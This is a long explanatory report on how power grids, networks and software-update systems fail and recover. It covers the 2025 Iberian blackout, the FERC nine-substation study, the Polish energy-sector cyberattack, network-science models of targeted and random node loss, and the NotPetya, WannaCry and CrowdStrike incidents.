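Some relays disconnected their plants even earlier. Owners had set the voltage thresholds too low or left out the short delay that lets a brief spike pass, and Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its transmission side was only 417.9 kV, which would have been acceptable anywhere in Europe. Albustami and Taha note that relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on the far side of its transformer, where it can be higher than what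 operators see on the main grid. A stricter national limit would have given the grid more margin, but it might therefore not have prevented the first disconnection.

The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some commentators blamed the blackout on renewable energy or a lack of inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning machines in conventional power stations provide. The simulations showed that Iberia would have fallen out of step with Europe even with far more inertia.

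Spain's power companies and its grid operator each have an interest in blaming the other for the blackout. Two of the largest power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States. EPRI emphasizes the operator's decisions, including more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. It also notes that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled to run than on any other day in 2025. UKERC emphasizes that some of the power stations hired to control the voltage seem to have underperformed. These accounts are compatible, and the panel, which had no mandate to assign liability, found fault with both the operation of the grid and the behaviour of the power stations.

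The Granada transformer was the first large loss, but that does not make it a single point of failure. It was carrying only about 1.4% of Spain's demand. Grid operators plan for the loss of any one such part, and they had calculated that morning that the grid could survive losing this one. With the voltage already so high, another plant's relay might well have started a similar cascade a little later. Guarding the transformer, or any other site, would not have changed the conditions that made the grid fragile.

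The failing plants shared a set of rules and settings. The fixed ratio applied to renewable plants across the country, and many owners had made similar mistakes with their relays. This common weakness turned into a cascade without involving any point of control. The large number of causes is partly good news, because there were several places where a better rule, a faster switch or a correct setting could have stopped the harm from growing.

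### The nine-substation study

Even if no single part can bring down a grid, losing a few carefully chosen parts at once might. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between US states, modelled this for substations, the sites where transformers raise the voltage for long-distance transmission or lower it for local use. The results leaked to the Wall Street Journal in March 2014. In the model, losing nine substations on a hot summer day, when the grid is near capacity, could black out the country from coast to coast. The country has 55,000 transmission substations according to TIME, or 45,000 according to Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014).

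This result is often cited alongside a more alarming memo, also seen by the Journal, which predicted that destroying nine substations and a transformer manufacturer would take down the whole US grid for "at least 18 months, probably longer". That figure is an estimate of repair time in a scenario that includes the loss of a factory. The model's main result was about how far a blackout could spread, although TIME reports that FERC expected such a blackout to last weeks or even months.

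Both are open to doubt. David Ortiz, an official at the Department of Energy, said the study might overstate the grid's vulnerability. Outside engineers cannot check its assumptions without the full study, which the department's inspector general thought the government should have classified. The United States has three main grids with only small links between them, so a national blackout would require all three to collapse. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that the model of large outages the Department of Energy had used to assess the risk of cyberattacks covered only part of the grid, as it had stood around 1980. That was a different model from FERC's, but its flaws are a reason not to take such results on trust.

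The 18-month claim is less convincing than the modelled result. After losing nine substations, the country would still have tens of thousands of others and nearly all its power stations and lines. Operators could restart much of the grid in separate pieces and ration power where it was short. Replacing the destroyed transformers could plausibly take 18 months, but it is much less plausible that the whole country would have no electricity for that long.

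The best real comparison is the April 2013 attack on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, which the authorities called sophisticated. Gunmen disabled the substation, but operators sent power around it and there was no blackout. This is good evidence that the grid could lose one important substation without a blackout, as its planners intend. It doesn't test the FERC result, which depends on losing nine substations at once on a day when the other lines have little spare capacity.

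In March 2014 FERC ordered the industry's reliability body to draft mandatory physical security standards within 90 days. Owners would have to identify the sites whose loss could cause a cascading failure, study the threats to them and protect them. FERC's acting chair, Cheryl LaFleur, expected the number of such sites to be small.

Protecting a short list of sites works well if the danger comes from a few large ones, but an attacker might also target many small ones. GAO found that FERC had decided which sites must meet its full cybersecurity standards without considering a coordinated attack on scattered sites too small to fall under them. A 2022 industry paper recommended changes, and the reliability body was still working on them in 2023.

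### The attack on Polish energy sites

An attack of roughly this kind took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snow and severe cold. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers were trying to destroy equipment and data and made no apparent attempt to profit.

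At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged devices that let the local grid companies monitor and control the sites remotely. The companies lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity because they could run without it. At the large heat plant, security software detected and blocked the attackers' destructive program.

CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to the farms to put electricity production at risk, but found that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the farms' combined capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 5% of the country's output.

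Politicians had made a blackout sound closer. Antoniuk's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia* quotes the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, as saying in January that the country had come "very close to a blackout". CERT Polska's finding deserves more weight because it rests on a technical investigation and the view of the national grid's operator. But the Polish grid's margin could be thinner on another day, as Spain's was.

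In August CERT Polska disclosed that a smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, was also attacked that day. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says that the attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant Controls via Private Cellular Network* (2026) reports that the attack began at about 7:00 a.m. and that by 7:30 staff were restoring the systems while the intruders were still active. The defences failed more seriously here because the attackers stopped physical machinery, but operators on site kept customers from losing heat or electricity.

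Investigators agree that the Russian state was responsible but disagree on which part of it. CERT Polska traced the computers and network equipment used in the attacks described in the January report to a group that security companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, among other names. The Record reports that the attacks were formally attributed to the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, in July 2026. The security company ESET instead blamed Sandworm, with "medium confidence" according to *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland’s power grid* (Paganini, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia’s Sandworm* links Sandworm to the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Another security company, Dragos, blamed a group it associates with Sandworm.

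The disagreement arises partly because ESET and CERT Polska looked at different evidence. ESET relied on similarities between the destructive program and Sandworm's earlier ones, which CERT Polska found too general to establish who was responsible. Sandworm's long record of destructive attacks supports ESET's view, while nobody had publicly tied Static Tundra to one before. CERT Polska could not rule out that Sandworm took part, and it has not attributed the attack on the smaller heat plant to anyone.

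Poland's many small generators make it less dependent on any single site. Disabling one large power station can remove over a gigawatt at once, whereas each wind or solar farm in this attack supplied little power. But the farms used the same few makes of control equipment, and CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites. This shared equipment and access became the new weak point and let one group of attackers damage 30 sites on the same day. If the same weaknesses had covered ten times as many farms of similar size, they would have put at risk capacity equal to about half of Poland's output.

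Rooftop solar panels in Spain had a similar problem without any attacker. Each was far too small for grid operators to monitor, but many had similar voltage limits and so disconnected together. Splitting generation among many owners makes a grid safer only to the extent that the pieces can fail separately.

### Stopping a cascade

The standard last defence is automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers so that the rest keep their power. When the frequency falls below set levels, relays disconnect one block of customers after another until demand matches supply again. In Britain in August 2019, a fall in frequency left over a million customers without power for nearly an hour, according to UKERC, but the country avoided a general blackout.

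In Spain and Portugal, load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the cascade. It responds to falling frequency, which indicates a shortage of power, but this cascade came from excessive voltage. By the time the frequency had fallen far enough to trigger load shedding, the grid had lost over 2.5 gigawatts of generation. EPRI adds that cutting off customers can make excessive voltage worse, since the lines then carry even less current. It can also disconnect solar panels in the same neighbourhoods when the grid badly needs their output.

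For this reason the panel wants defence plans that also respond to fast changes in voltage. Its more basic advice is to prevent voltage from getting out of control. It recommends that renewable plants control voltage actively, shunt reactors switch on automatically, Spain keep to the European limit of 420 kV, and grid operators check the settings of power stations' relays. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied to the causes of the blackout. The technology for them already exists, but they are voluntary, and the panel has no power to check whether anyone follows them.

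Operators could also get better warning. Albustami and Taha developed a method that checks whether each possible disconnection or switching action would push the voltage at any relay past its limit before other equipment could bring it down. They tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the time the relays take to act. A real operator would need accurate information about thousands of relays, but the Spanish investigation found that such information was often missing or wrong.

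Splitting the grid into islands, each balancing its own supply and demand, can confine a cascade that has already started. On 28 April, the relays on the lines to France did this by disconnecting Iberia as it fell out of step with the rest of the European grid. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe was almost unaffected, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* counts the automatic separation among the things that worked well. Spain and Portugal lost their neighbours' support in the last few seconds before the blackout. But the panel thinks the collapse could no longer be stopped by then, so keeping the lines connected would have put France at risk for little gain.

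### Getting the power back

Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. In a black start, operators use the few stations that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones, to energise nearby lines and start other stations. They then reconnect customers a little at a time, because adding too much demand or solar power at once can bring down the small restored section of the grid.

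Spain also had help from its neighbours. Operators re-energised a line from France at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco at 13:04 (ENTSO-E, 2025). Several Spanish black starts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore those areas from neighbouring ones. Portugal was worse off because its only land neighbour had no power to spare. Its two black-start stations succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts, and operators re-energised a line from Spain at 18:36. Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22 the next day and Spain at about 04:00. By 07:00 Spain had restored 99.95% of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

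These times show why it mattered that the cascade stopped at the French border. If France had also lost power, Spain would have had to rely much more on black starts, which often failed. A connection that can spread a cascade to a neighboring grid can also bring in power from that grid an hour later to help with recovery.

The panel recommends realistic black-start tests at least every three years. It also recommends that grid operators and important power stations have voice communications that work for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network, because some local grid companies and power stations could not make calls during the blackout. Both measures would cost little compared with a day without electricity for 50 million people.

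A grid can recover quickly only if its equipment still works. The relays that spread the Iberian cascade also protected the transformers from excess voltage, which is a large part of why the recovery took hours instead of months. Recovery could take much longer after an attack that destroyed transformers. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and in recent years buyers have commonly waited two years or more for delivery. Grid companies can shorten the wait by keeping spares and agreeing to share them, but many large transformers suit only one voltage and layout, and moving one that weighs hundreds of tonnes can take weeks. Standard designs would let one spare serve many sites, though a flaw in the design would then affect all of them.

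## What network models say about removing or protecting a few points

Researchers have explored, in many kinds of network, the idea that losing a few well-chosen parts can do far more damage than losing many random ones. The nine-substation study applied this idea to electricity. Researchers usually test it by deleting parts of a network on a computer and measuring how much of the rest stays connected.

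In these models, a network is a set of nodes joined by links. The nodes might be substations joined by power lines, people joined by friendships, or web pages joined by hyperlinks. A node's degree is its number of links, and a hub is a node with far more links than most.

### Random losses and lost hubs

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Each link joins two nodes, so nodes in both networks had four links on average. In the even network, links joined random pairs of nodes, and most nodes had close to four links. The other network grew one node at a time, and new nodes tended to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few very large hubs. Researchers call such a network "scale-free", meaning the share of nodes with k links falls off as a power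 of k (here 1/k³), slowly enough for very large hubs to appear.

Deleting a random 5% of the nodes in the hub network did not change the average number of steps between the remaining nodes. Most nodes in this network have only a few links, so random deletion rarely removes a hub. Deleting the 5% of nodes with the most links doubled the average distance, and deleting about 18%, again starting with the most linked, broke the network into small fragments. In the even network, distances were about the same whether nodes were deleted at random or starting with the most linked.

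They then ran the same test on maps of real networks. A map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each a whole network run by one organisation, fell apart after losing its most connected 3%. A sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart after losing its most connected 6.7%. A later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, reports a similar pattern in food webs, which fragment after losing about 95% of species at random, but only about 20% if the most connected species go first.

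A network's performance degrades well before it breaks into disconnected pieces. Deleting the most connected 2.5% of nodes on a map of the internet more than tripled the average distance between the remaining nodes.

### The threshold for random loss

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out how much random loss a network can take. The fraction of nodes that must go before it falls apart is

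f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

where κ (kappa) is the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree.

The formula comes from counting the links that lead onward from a node reached by following a random link. Such a node is more likely to be a hub than an ordinary node, because hubs have more links, and it has κ links on average. One of these is the link just followed, which leaves κ − 1 others. If a fraction f of all nodes has failed, an average of (1 − f)(κ − 1) of those others still lead to a working node. The network holds together while that average is above one, and setting it equal to one gives the formula.

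Two networks with the same mean degree can have very different thresholds. In an evenly wired random network with a mean degree of 4, the mean squared degree is 20, so κ is 5 and 75% of the nodes must fail. If one node in every 185 instead has 188 links and the other 184 have three each, the mean degree is still 4. But the mean squared degree is 200, so κ is 50 and about 98% of the nodes must fail.

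Albert and colleagues gave a much lower threshold, 28%, for their even network, which also had a mean degree of 4, but the formula is the better guide. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of the field, gives the same result for evenly wired random networks more simply, as 1 − 1/(mean degree).

Cohen and colleagues put the threshold above 99% for their model of the internet. Below that threshold, the formula establishes only that some large cluster still exists. After 90% of the nodes have failed, that cluster can contain at most a tenth of the original network.

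### Immunising the hubs

Random failures rarely break up a hub network, and for the same reason an infection in it is hard to stop. Vaccinating a person has the same effect as deleting a node, because that person no longer passes on the disease. In a hub network, random vaccination has to reach almost everyone to break the network of possible infections into disconnected parts.

The usual rule for vaccination assumes a well-mixed population, in which anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. If each case infects R others when nobody is immune, random immunisation must cover 1 − 1/R of the population, so that each case infects fewer than one other person on average. An R of 4 requires 75% coverage. Measles requires about 95% coverage, which implies an R of 20. The rule has the same form as the threshold for random loss, with R in place of κ − 1.

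Immunising the hubs first greatly reduces the number of nodes that need immunising. In the example with one hub in every 185 nodes, if an infection crosses every link it can, random immunisation would have to cover 98% of the nodes. Immunising only the hubs, about 0.5% of the nodes, removes a quarter of the link ends and lowers κ among the rest to about 2.5. Immunising a random third of the remaining nodes would then be enough.

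Hubs are hard to find. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that the knowledge that makes targeting them so effective is rarely available. For example, nobody has a full list of who meets whom in a city.

In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003) found a way around this, which they call acquaintance immunisation. Health workers pick people at random, ask each to name a random contact, and vaccinate the contact. This works because people with many contacts are more likely to be named. In the example above, a random contact of a randomly chosen node has about a one in four chance of being a hub, compared with one in 185 for the node itself.

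In their scale-free models, this lowered the share that needed immunising from nearly 100% to about 25%. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) gives a similar range, 20% to 25%, and notes that targeting with a full map still does better. The method's inventors also expected it to produce more honest answers, because people might exaggerate their own contacts to get a vaccine but have less reason to lie about someone else's. They did not test this.

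A company that manages its own computers often already has a map of its network and could protect the most connected machines directly. Acquaintance immunisation is more useful where no single organisation can see the whole network.

### The smallest set that matters

Even with a full map of the network, ranking nodes by their number of links can pick the wrong ones. Hubs often link to each other, so protecting one may add little if its neighbour is already protected. In *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, Morone and Makse (2015) looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks up a network, which is also the smallest set to immunise to prevent a large epidemic.

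Checking every possible set would take far too long in a large network, so they score each node by

(k − 1) × the sum of (k′ − 1)

where k is the node's own degree and k′ is the degree of each node at a chosen distance from it. Their method removes the node with the highest score, recalculates the others and repeats until no large cluster remains.

Suppose the chosen distance is one step. A hub with 21 links, all to nodes with two links each, scores 20 × 21 × 1 = 420. A node with four links, all to hubs with 51 links each, scores 3 × 4 × 50 = 600. The second node matters more because it joins large parts of the network, although it would be near the bottom of a list sorted by number of links.

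On a network of Twitter users, the method found a set of users whose removal left no large connected cluster. Removing the same number of users chosen by simpler rankings, including number of connections (degree), left 30% to 70% of the network connected. Breaking up the network with those rankings required removing about 50% more users. The method also required fewer immunisations than simpler methods on a network built from the phone calls of 14 million people in Mexico.

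The mathematics is strictly valid only for networks with few closed loops, though Morone and Makse expect it to work if loops are not too dense. It also treats every node as equally valuable and equally easy to protect. For someone listing critical sites, the useful lesson is to look at which parts of the network a site joins, as well as how many connections it has.

### Two networks that need each other

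The models so far treat each network in isolation, but power stations need communications to control them, and communications equipment needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks in which each node depends on one partner in the other network.

When some nodes fail in the first network, their partners in the second fail too. The second network loses links and splits, and any nodes cut off from its main cluster stop working. Their partners in the first network then fail, which may cut off more nodes there. This continues until nothing else fails or both networks are in pieces.

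Two coupled, evenly wired random networks with the same mean degree keep working only if the fraction of nodes that survives the initial loss in one network is at least 2.4554 divided by the mean degree. With a mean degree of 4, that is about 61%, so a random loss of 39% in one network destroys both. Either network alone could withstand a 75% loss. A single network shrinks gradually as losses approach its threshold, but the coupled pair collapses suddenly, with about 31% of its nodes still working together just beforehand. Operators who watched only the size of the working cluster might therefore get little warning.

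Hubs also protect much less against random failure when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node is cut off. At the same mean degree, a network with bigger hubs also has more nodes with few links, which are easier to cut off.

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrate this with the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003, in which power failures disabled communications equipment, which caused more power failures. They used the real locations of power stations and internet servers but assumed that each server depended on the nearest station. Their simulation therefore shows how such a cascade could develop, but it is weak evidence of how the 2003 blackout spread.

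*Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) examined how many nodes would have to be removed for everything in Italy's two networks to fail, and found that the pair was robust to total failure, although parts of it were very vulnerable. The one-to-one dependence in the original model is probably too pessimistic for most infrastructure, since a server with a battery or a second power supply can outlast its nearest power station. But the model does explain why such backups help so much. The 24-hour independent phone links recommended after the Iberian blackout would break the same loop between power and communications.

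### Shutting parts down early

Deleting nodes can also limit a cascade that has already begun. *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (Motter, 2004) models a network in which traffic takes the shortest routes and each node can handle its normal load plus a fixed margin. If a busy node fails, its traffic moves to other nodes and can start a cascade.

In one test, each of 5,000 nodes could carry 50% more than its normal load. Removing the five busiest started a cascade that left about 6% of the network connected. Motter then tried shutting down some of the least busy nodes right after the initial loss, before overloads spread. With the best number of shutdowns, about 60% of the network stayed connected.

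Shutting down nodes that carry little traffic helps limit a cascade. These nodes are on the network's periphery and send out more traffic than they carry for others, so removing them relieves the busy central nodes without breaking many routes. The cascade continues if operators remove too few nodes, but if they remove too many, the shutdowns themselves do most of the damage.

Load shedding on a grid works in a similar way. Motter calls the strategy costless because it needs no new equipment, but the people at the edges of the grid lose power. Someone, or some automatic system, must also have the authority to disconnect them in the short time before the overload spreads. Load shedding also has to address the right problem, which it did not in Spain and Portugal.

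### Checking the models against a grid

Most of these models measure whether a network's parts are still connected, but a connected grid can still fail. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared a simulation of power flows with measures based only on connections. They used data on 40 areas of the eastern United States grid, which together have 29,261 nodes.

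In many simple models, a failed node's load moves to its immediate neighbours. Electricity in a real grid instead redistributes over all the available paths, so a failure can overload a distant line and leave a nearby one carrying no power.

One measure, the share of power stations that an average node could no longer reach, had a correlation of only 0.477 with the size of the simulated blackout, so it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Many failures that barely affected the connections led to very large blackouts. The kind of attack that appeared most dangerous also depended on the measure used, so a planner who relied on a connection map could spend money protecting the wrong sites.

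However, losing the ten nodes that carried the most power in an area blacked out 72% of its demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. Hines and colleagues conclude that protecting busy, well-connected substations is likely to be cost-effective.

Their simulation used a standard approximation that ignores changes in voltage, so it could not have reproduced the Iberian cascade.

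### Where the internet's hubs are

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argue that the internet's physical equipment does not have a fatal weakness at its hubs, although the internet was the most famous example of a network with one. A router, the machine that directs internet traffic, can process only so much data, so it can serve either many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so engineers combine traffic from many users before sending it across a country. As a result, the core consists of fast routers with few links. The routers with many links are at the edges, where losing one cuts off only local users.

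Model networks with exactly the same list of node degrees show how much the arrangement matters. One had its hubs in the middle, as in a typical scale-free model, and another followed engineering practice. The engineered network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic as the hub network. It also coped well with losing its most important routers, and still outperformed the undamaged hub network after substantial losses.

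This shows that knowing how many links each node has is little help in predicting what will happen when a hub fails. It does not directly refute the 3% figure from Albert and colleagues, whose map showed links between organisations' networks rather than between individual routers. A related paper, *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, accepts that scale-free models may still suit social or virtual networks, which are less limited by cables and budgets.

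### How common such networks are

Scale-free networks may also be less common than early studies suggested. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested nearly 1,000 sets of network data from biology, technology, transport and society. For most, a log-normal distribution fitted the degrees at least as well as a power law. In a 2018 preprint, they reported that only 4% of 927 data sets met their strictest definition of scale-free, while 52% met the loosest. Social networks were weakly scale-free at best, and the few strongly scale-free networks were technological or biological.

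Other researchers disputed this in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), arguing that many real networks follow the pattern once the analysis allows for their limited size. Holme (2019) suggested in *Rare and everywhere* that much of the controversy would disappear if researchers adjusted their terms.

The dispute matters less for protecting a network than it seems, because the threshold for random loss depends on κ, which is high whenever a few nodes have far more links than the rest. The example with one hub in every 185 nodes is not scale-free, because its nodes have only two different degrees, yet random loss would have to reach 98% to break it. Broido and Clauset's result does mean that we can't assume a network has such hubs without measuring them.

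### Tests from 2026

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) tested a large library of computer-checked mathematics, in which definitions and theorems build on one another. On one map of the library, with 10,097 nodes, deleting a random 20% left 79.8% of the original nodes in the main cluster, so almost nothing broke away beyond the deleted nodes. Deleting the 20% ranked most important by a standard measure left 20.8%. On a more detailed map, the same targeted deletion left 46.1%, so the damage depends heavily on how researchers draw the map. The test also ignored the direction of the links, so a theorem could count as connected to the main cluster after losing a result that its proof needs.

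*Simultaneous Degradation of Percolation and Cascade Robustness Under Targeted Hub Removal* (2026) found that, in all five real networks tested, removing the top 10% of hubs allowed cascades in the rest of the network under conditions that had previously prevented them. But even at their worst, these cascades reached only about 0.8% to 6% of the nodes.

Both studies used maps of real networks but simulated the failures. Their results and those of Hines and colleagues support the view that a targeted loss usually does more damage than a random loss of the same size. The results are no reason to expect a percentage measured on one network to apply to another. A planner who wants to know how many substations or servers a country can tolerate losing has to model how those particular systems work.

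### Parts that fail while still running

Nearly all of these experiments delete nodes, but a compromised point of control usually keeps running. Doyle and colleagues consider this kind of failure the internet's real weakness. The internet's rules let traffic go around any part that goes missing, but they offer much less protection against a part that "fails on", meaning it stays connected and misbehaves, as when an attacker hijacks it.

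The Hawaii alert and the Google outage were failures of this kind. A model that measures only the effect of losing a node would not capture the danger.

The immunisation models fit these cases better because they represent what passes along the links. An immunised hub stays connected and does its normal work, but no longer passes on the infection. Similarly, an independent check at a point of control can stop bad instructions from being passed on without interrupting normal work, provided it can recognise them.

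## Software updates and worms

Software companies attach a digital signature to each update, and customers' computers reject any update without a valid one. The signature shows that the update came from the company and that nobody changed it on the way. Like the president's launch code, it confirms who sent the instructions but doesn't show that they are safe, so when a company signs a harmful update, every customer's computer accepts it.

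An update service is a single point of control. Updates have to replace protected parts of a system, so the program that installs them usually has permission to change or delete almost anything. Security software often runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. Many machines install updates automatically, within minutes or hours of release.

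Installing updates quickly matters because many of them are patches, which fix flaws that attackers could use, and a machine stays exposed until it is patched. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected machines whose owners had not installed a patch. NotPetya, six weeks later, and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 started on machines that had installed an update. Updating faster would have helped against WannaCry but done harm in the other two cases.

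### NotPetya

In 2017 most companies doing business in Ukraine used M.E.Doc, a program for accounts and tax returns. Hackers broke into the systems of the small firm that made it and, from April, hid a back door in some of its updates. On 27 June they used the back door to send out NotPetya, a worm that scrambled the disks of the machines it infected. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because nobody could unscramble the data. The US and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

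NotPetya first reached M.E.Doc's customers through a software update, then spread from computer to computer inside their networks. It spread partly through Windows flaws that Microsoft had patched in March. It also reused passwords it found on infected machines, so one unpatched computer could be enough to infect a network of patched ones. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that it took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, which is faster than any human team can respond.

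The worm spread beyond Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies. Maersk, the Danish shipping group, had nearly a fifth of the world's container capacity at the time. According to Greenberg, its staff had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odessa. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. Meanwhile, staff took bookings by phone and private email, and the company's chairman later said it had still moved about 80% of its normal volume.

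Maersk recovered from NotPetya as quickly as it did partly by accident. About 150 servers around the world held the records of who could log in to what, and the network could not run without those records. Each server backed up the others, which works well when one fails, but NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana. A power cut had knocked that server offline before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to England.

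The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Six of the largest corporate victims reported combined losses of about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck and up to $300 million at Maersk. The rest would have to come from a very large number of smaller victims, so the $10 billion figure is rough.

Attackers still compromise suppliers to reach their customers. The Los Angeles Times' *It’s not fine* reports that in November 2026 researchers found malicious code in Optimizely, a website-testing tool used by 178 organisations, including CNN and the BBC. The researchers said the code let the attackers steal data from visitors to those organisations' sites.

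### WannaCry

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, beginning on 12 May 2017. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, and it spread between Windows machines without anyone clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept the flaw that WannaCry used secret for its own spying, and a hacking group published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, 59 days before the attack. In England the worm disrupted about a third of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services. The National Audit Office estimated that the NHS cancelled over 19,000 appointments as a result.

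Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered it that afternoon for about $11, and the worm stopped spreading within hours.

This worked because each new copy of the worm first tried to contact the domain and went ahead only if it got no answer. Once Hutchins's server began to answer, new copies shut down worldwide. The worm's makers had in effect built a single point of control into it. They may have meant the check as a way to avoid study, since researchers often run suspect programs on isolated machines that answer every request.

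Luck played a large part in stopping the worm. Hutchins routinely registered domains that malware contacted, to count infections, and did not know that registering this one would stop the worm. The worm's makers could easily have left out the check for the domain. Within days researchers found a version without it, which did little damage only because its encryption component was broken. Other attackers flooded the domain with junk traffic, and if they had knocked it offline, new copies of the worm would have spread and encrypted files again. Registering the domain also did not help people whose files the worm had already encrypted.

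The patch was the dependable defence, but many owners ignored it even after WannaCry made front pages around the world. NotPetya infected unpatched machines through the same flaw 46 days later.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs in the Windows kernel. In 2024 the company released new versions every few weeks, and cautious customers could stay a version or two behind. It also released small content files that described new kinds of attack to look for, and these went to all customers at once, including those running older versions.

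At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty content file. Engineers withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate, or roughly 109,000 a minute.

That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to the Congressional Research Service, as reported by Business Standard. But big organisations buy this kind of software, so the affected machines included some at airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies. A worm that hit home computers at random could have infected far more machines and caused less disruption.

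Withdrawing the file did not help machines that had already crashed, because they crashed again at each restart, usually before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start most of the machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Many disks were encrypted, and each of these needed its own recovery key. CrowdStrike reported about 99% of machines back online by 29 July.

Parametrix, an outage insurer, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its own loss at $500 million. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they checked, though CrowdStrike disputes their method.

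CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a miscount. A feature added in February used content files that could refer to 21 pieces of information about activity on a machine, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier content file accepted any value in the 21st place. The July file was the first to require a particular value there. Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and because it was running in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

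The company had a tool that checked content files before release, but the tool passed this file because it was built on the same assumption, that the program would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike now releases content files in stages, lets customers choose when to install them, and has changed Falcon to count the values before reading them. In June 2025, eleven months after the CrowdStrike outage, Google had an outage that followed nearly the same pattern, in which a data file sent worldwide at once triggered a dormant fault in the code.

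### The defences and their costs

In a staged release, a company sends an update to its own machines first, then to perhaps 1% of customers' machines, then to larger and larger groups. Engineers watch for crashes between stages and stop the release if there are too many. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Releasing an update in stages delays it and catches only faults that appear during the delay. An attacker can make a malicious update behave normally until it has reached everyone. M.E.Doc's back door did little visible harm for more than two months, so a staged release would almost certainly not have caught it.

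Automatic rollback shortens recovery. The machine keeps the previous version of the software and returns to it after, say, three failed starts. This could have let most of the machines that CrowdStrike crashed recover in minutes without a technician. Rollback takes storage and a lot of testing. It also brings back any flaws the update fixed, so software makers have to prevent attackers from triggering it. Rollback would not have helped against NotPetya, which destroyed data as well as software.

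A company can limit a worm's spread by putting barriers between its networks in different offices, factories and countries, and by using different administrator passwords in each part. This would have made it much harder for a worm in Maersk's Odessa office to reach the rest of the company. Separation requires more equipment and makes more work for staff who need access to several parts. They tend to ask for exceptions, which give a worm a way across. Separation also does little against a malicious update, because machines in every part may take updates from the same supplier.

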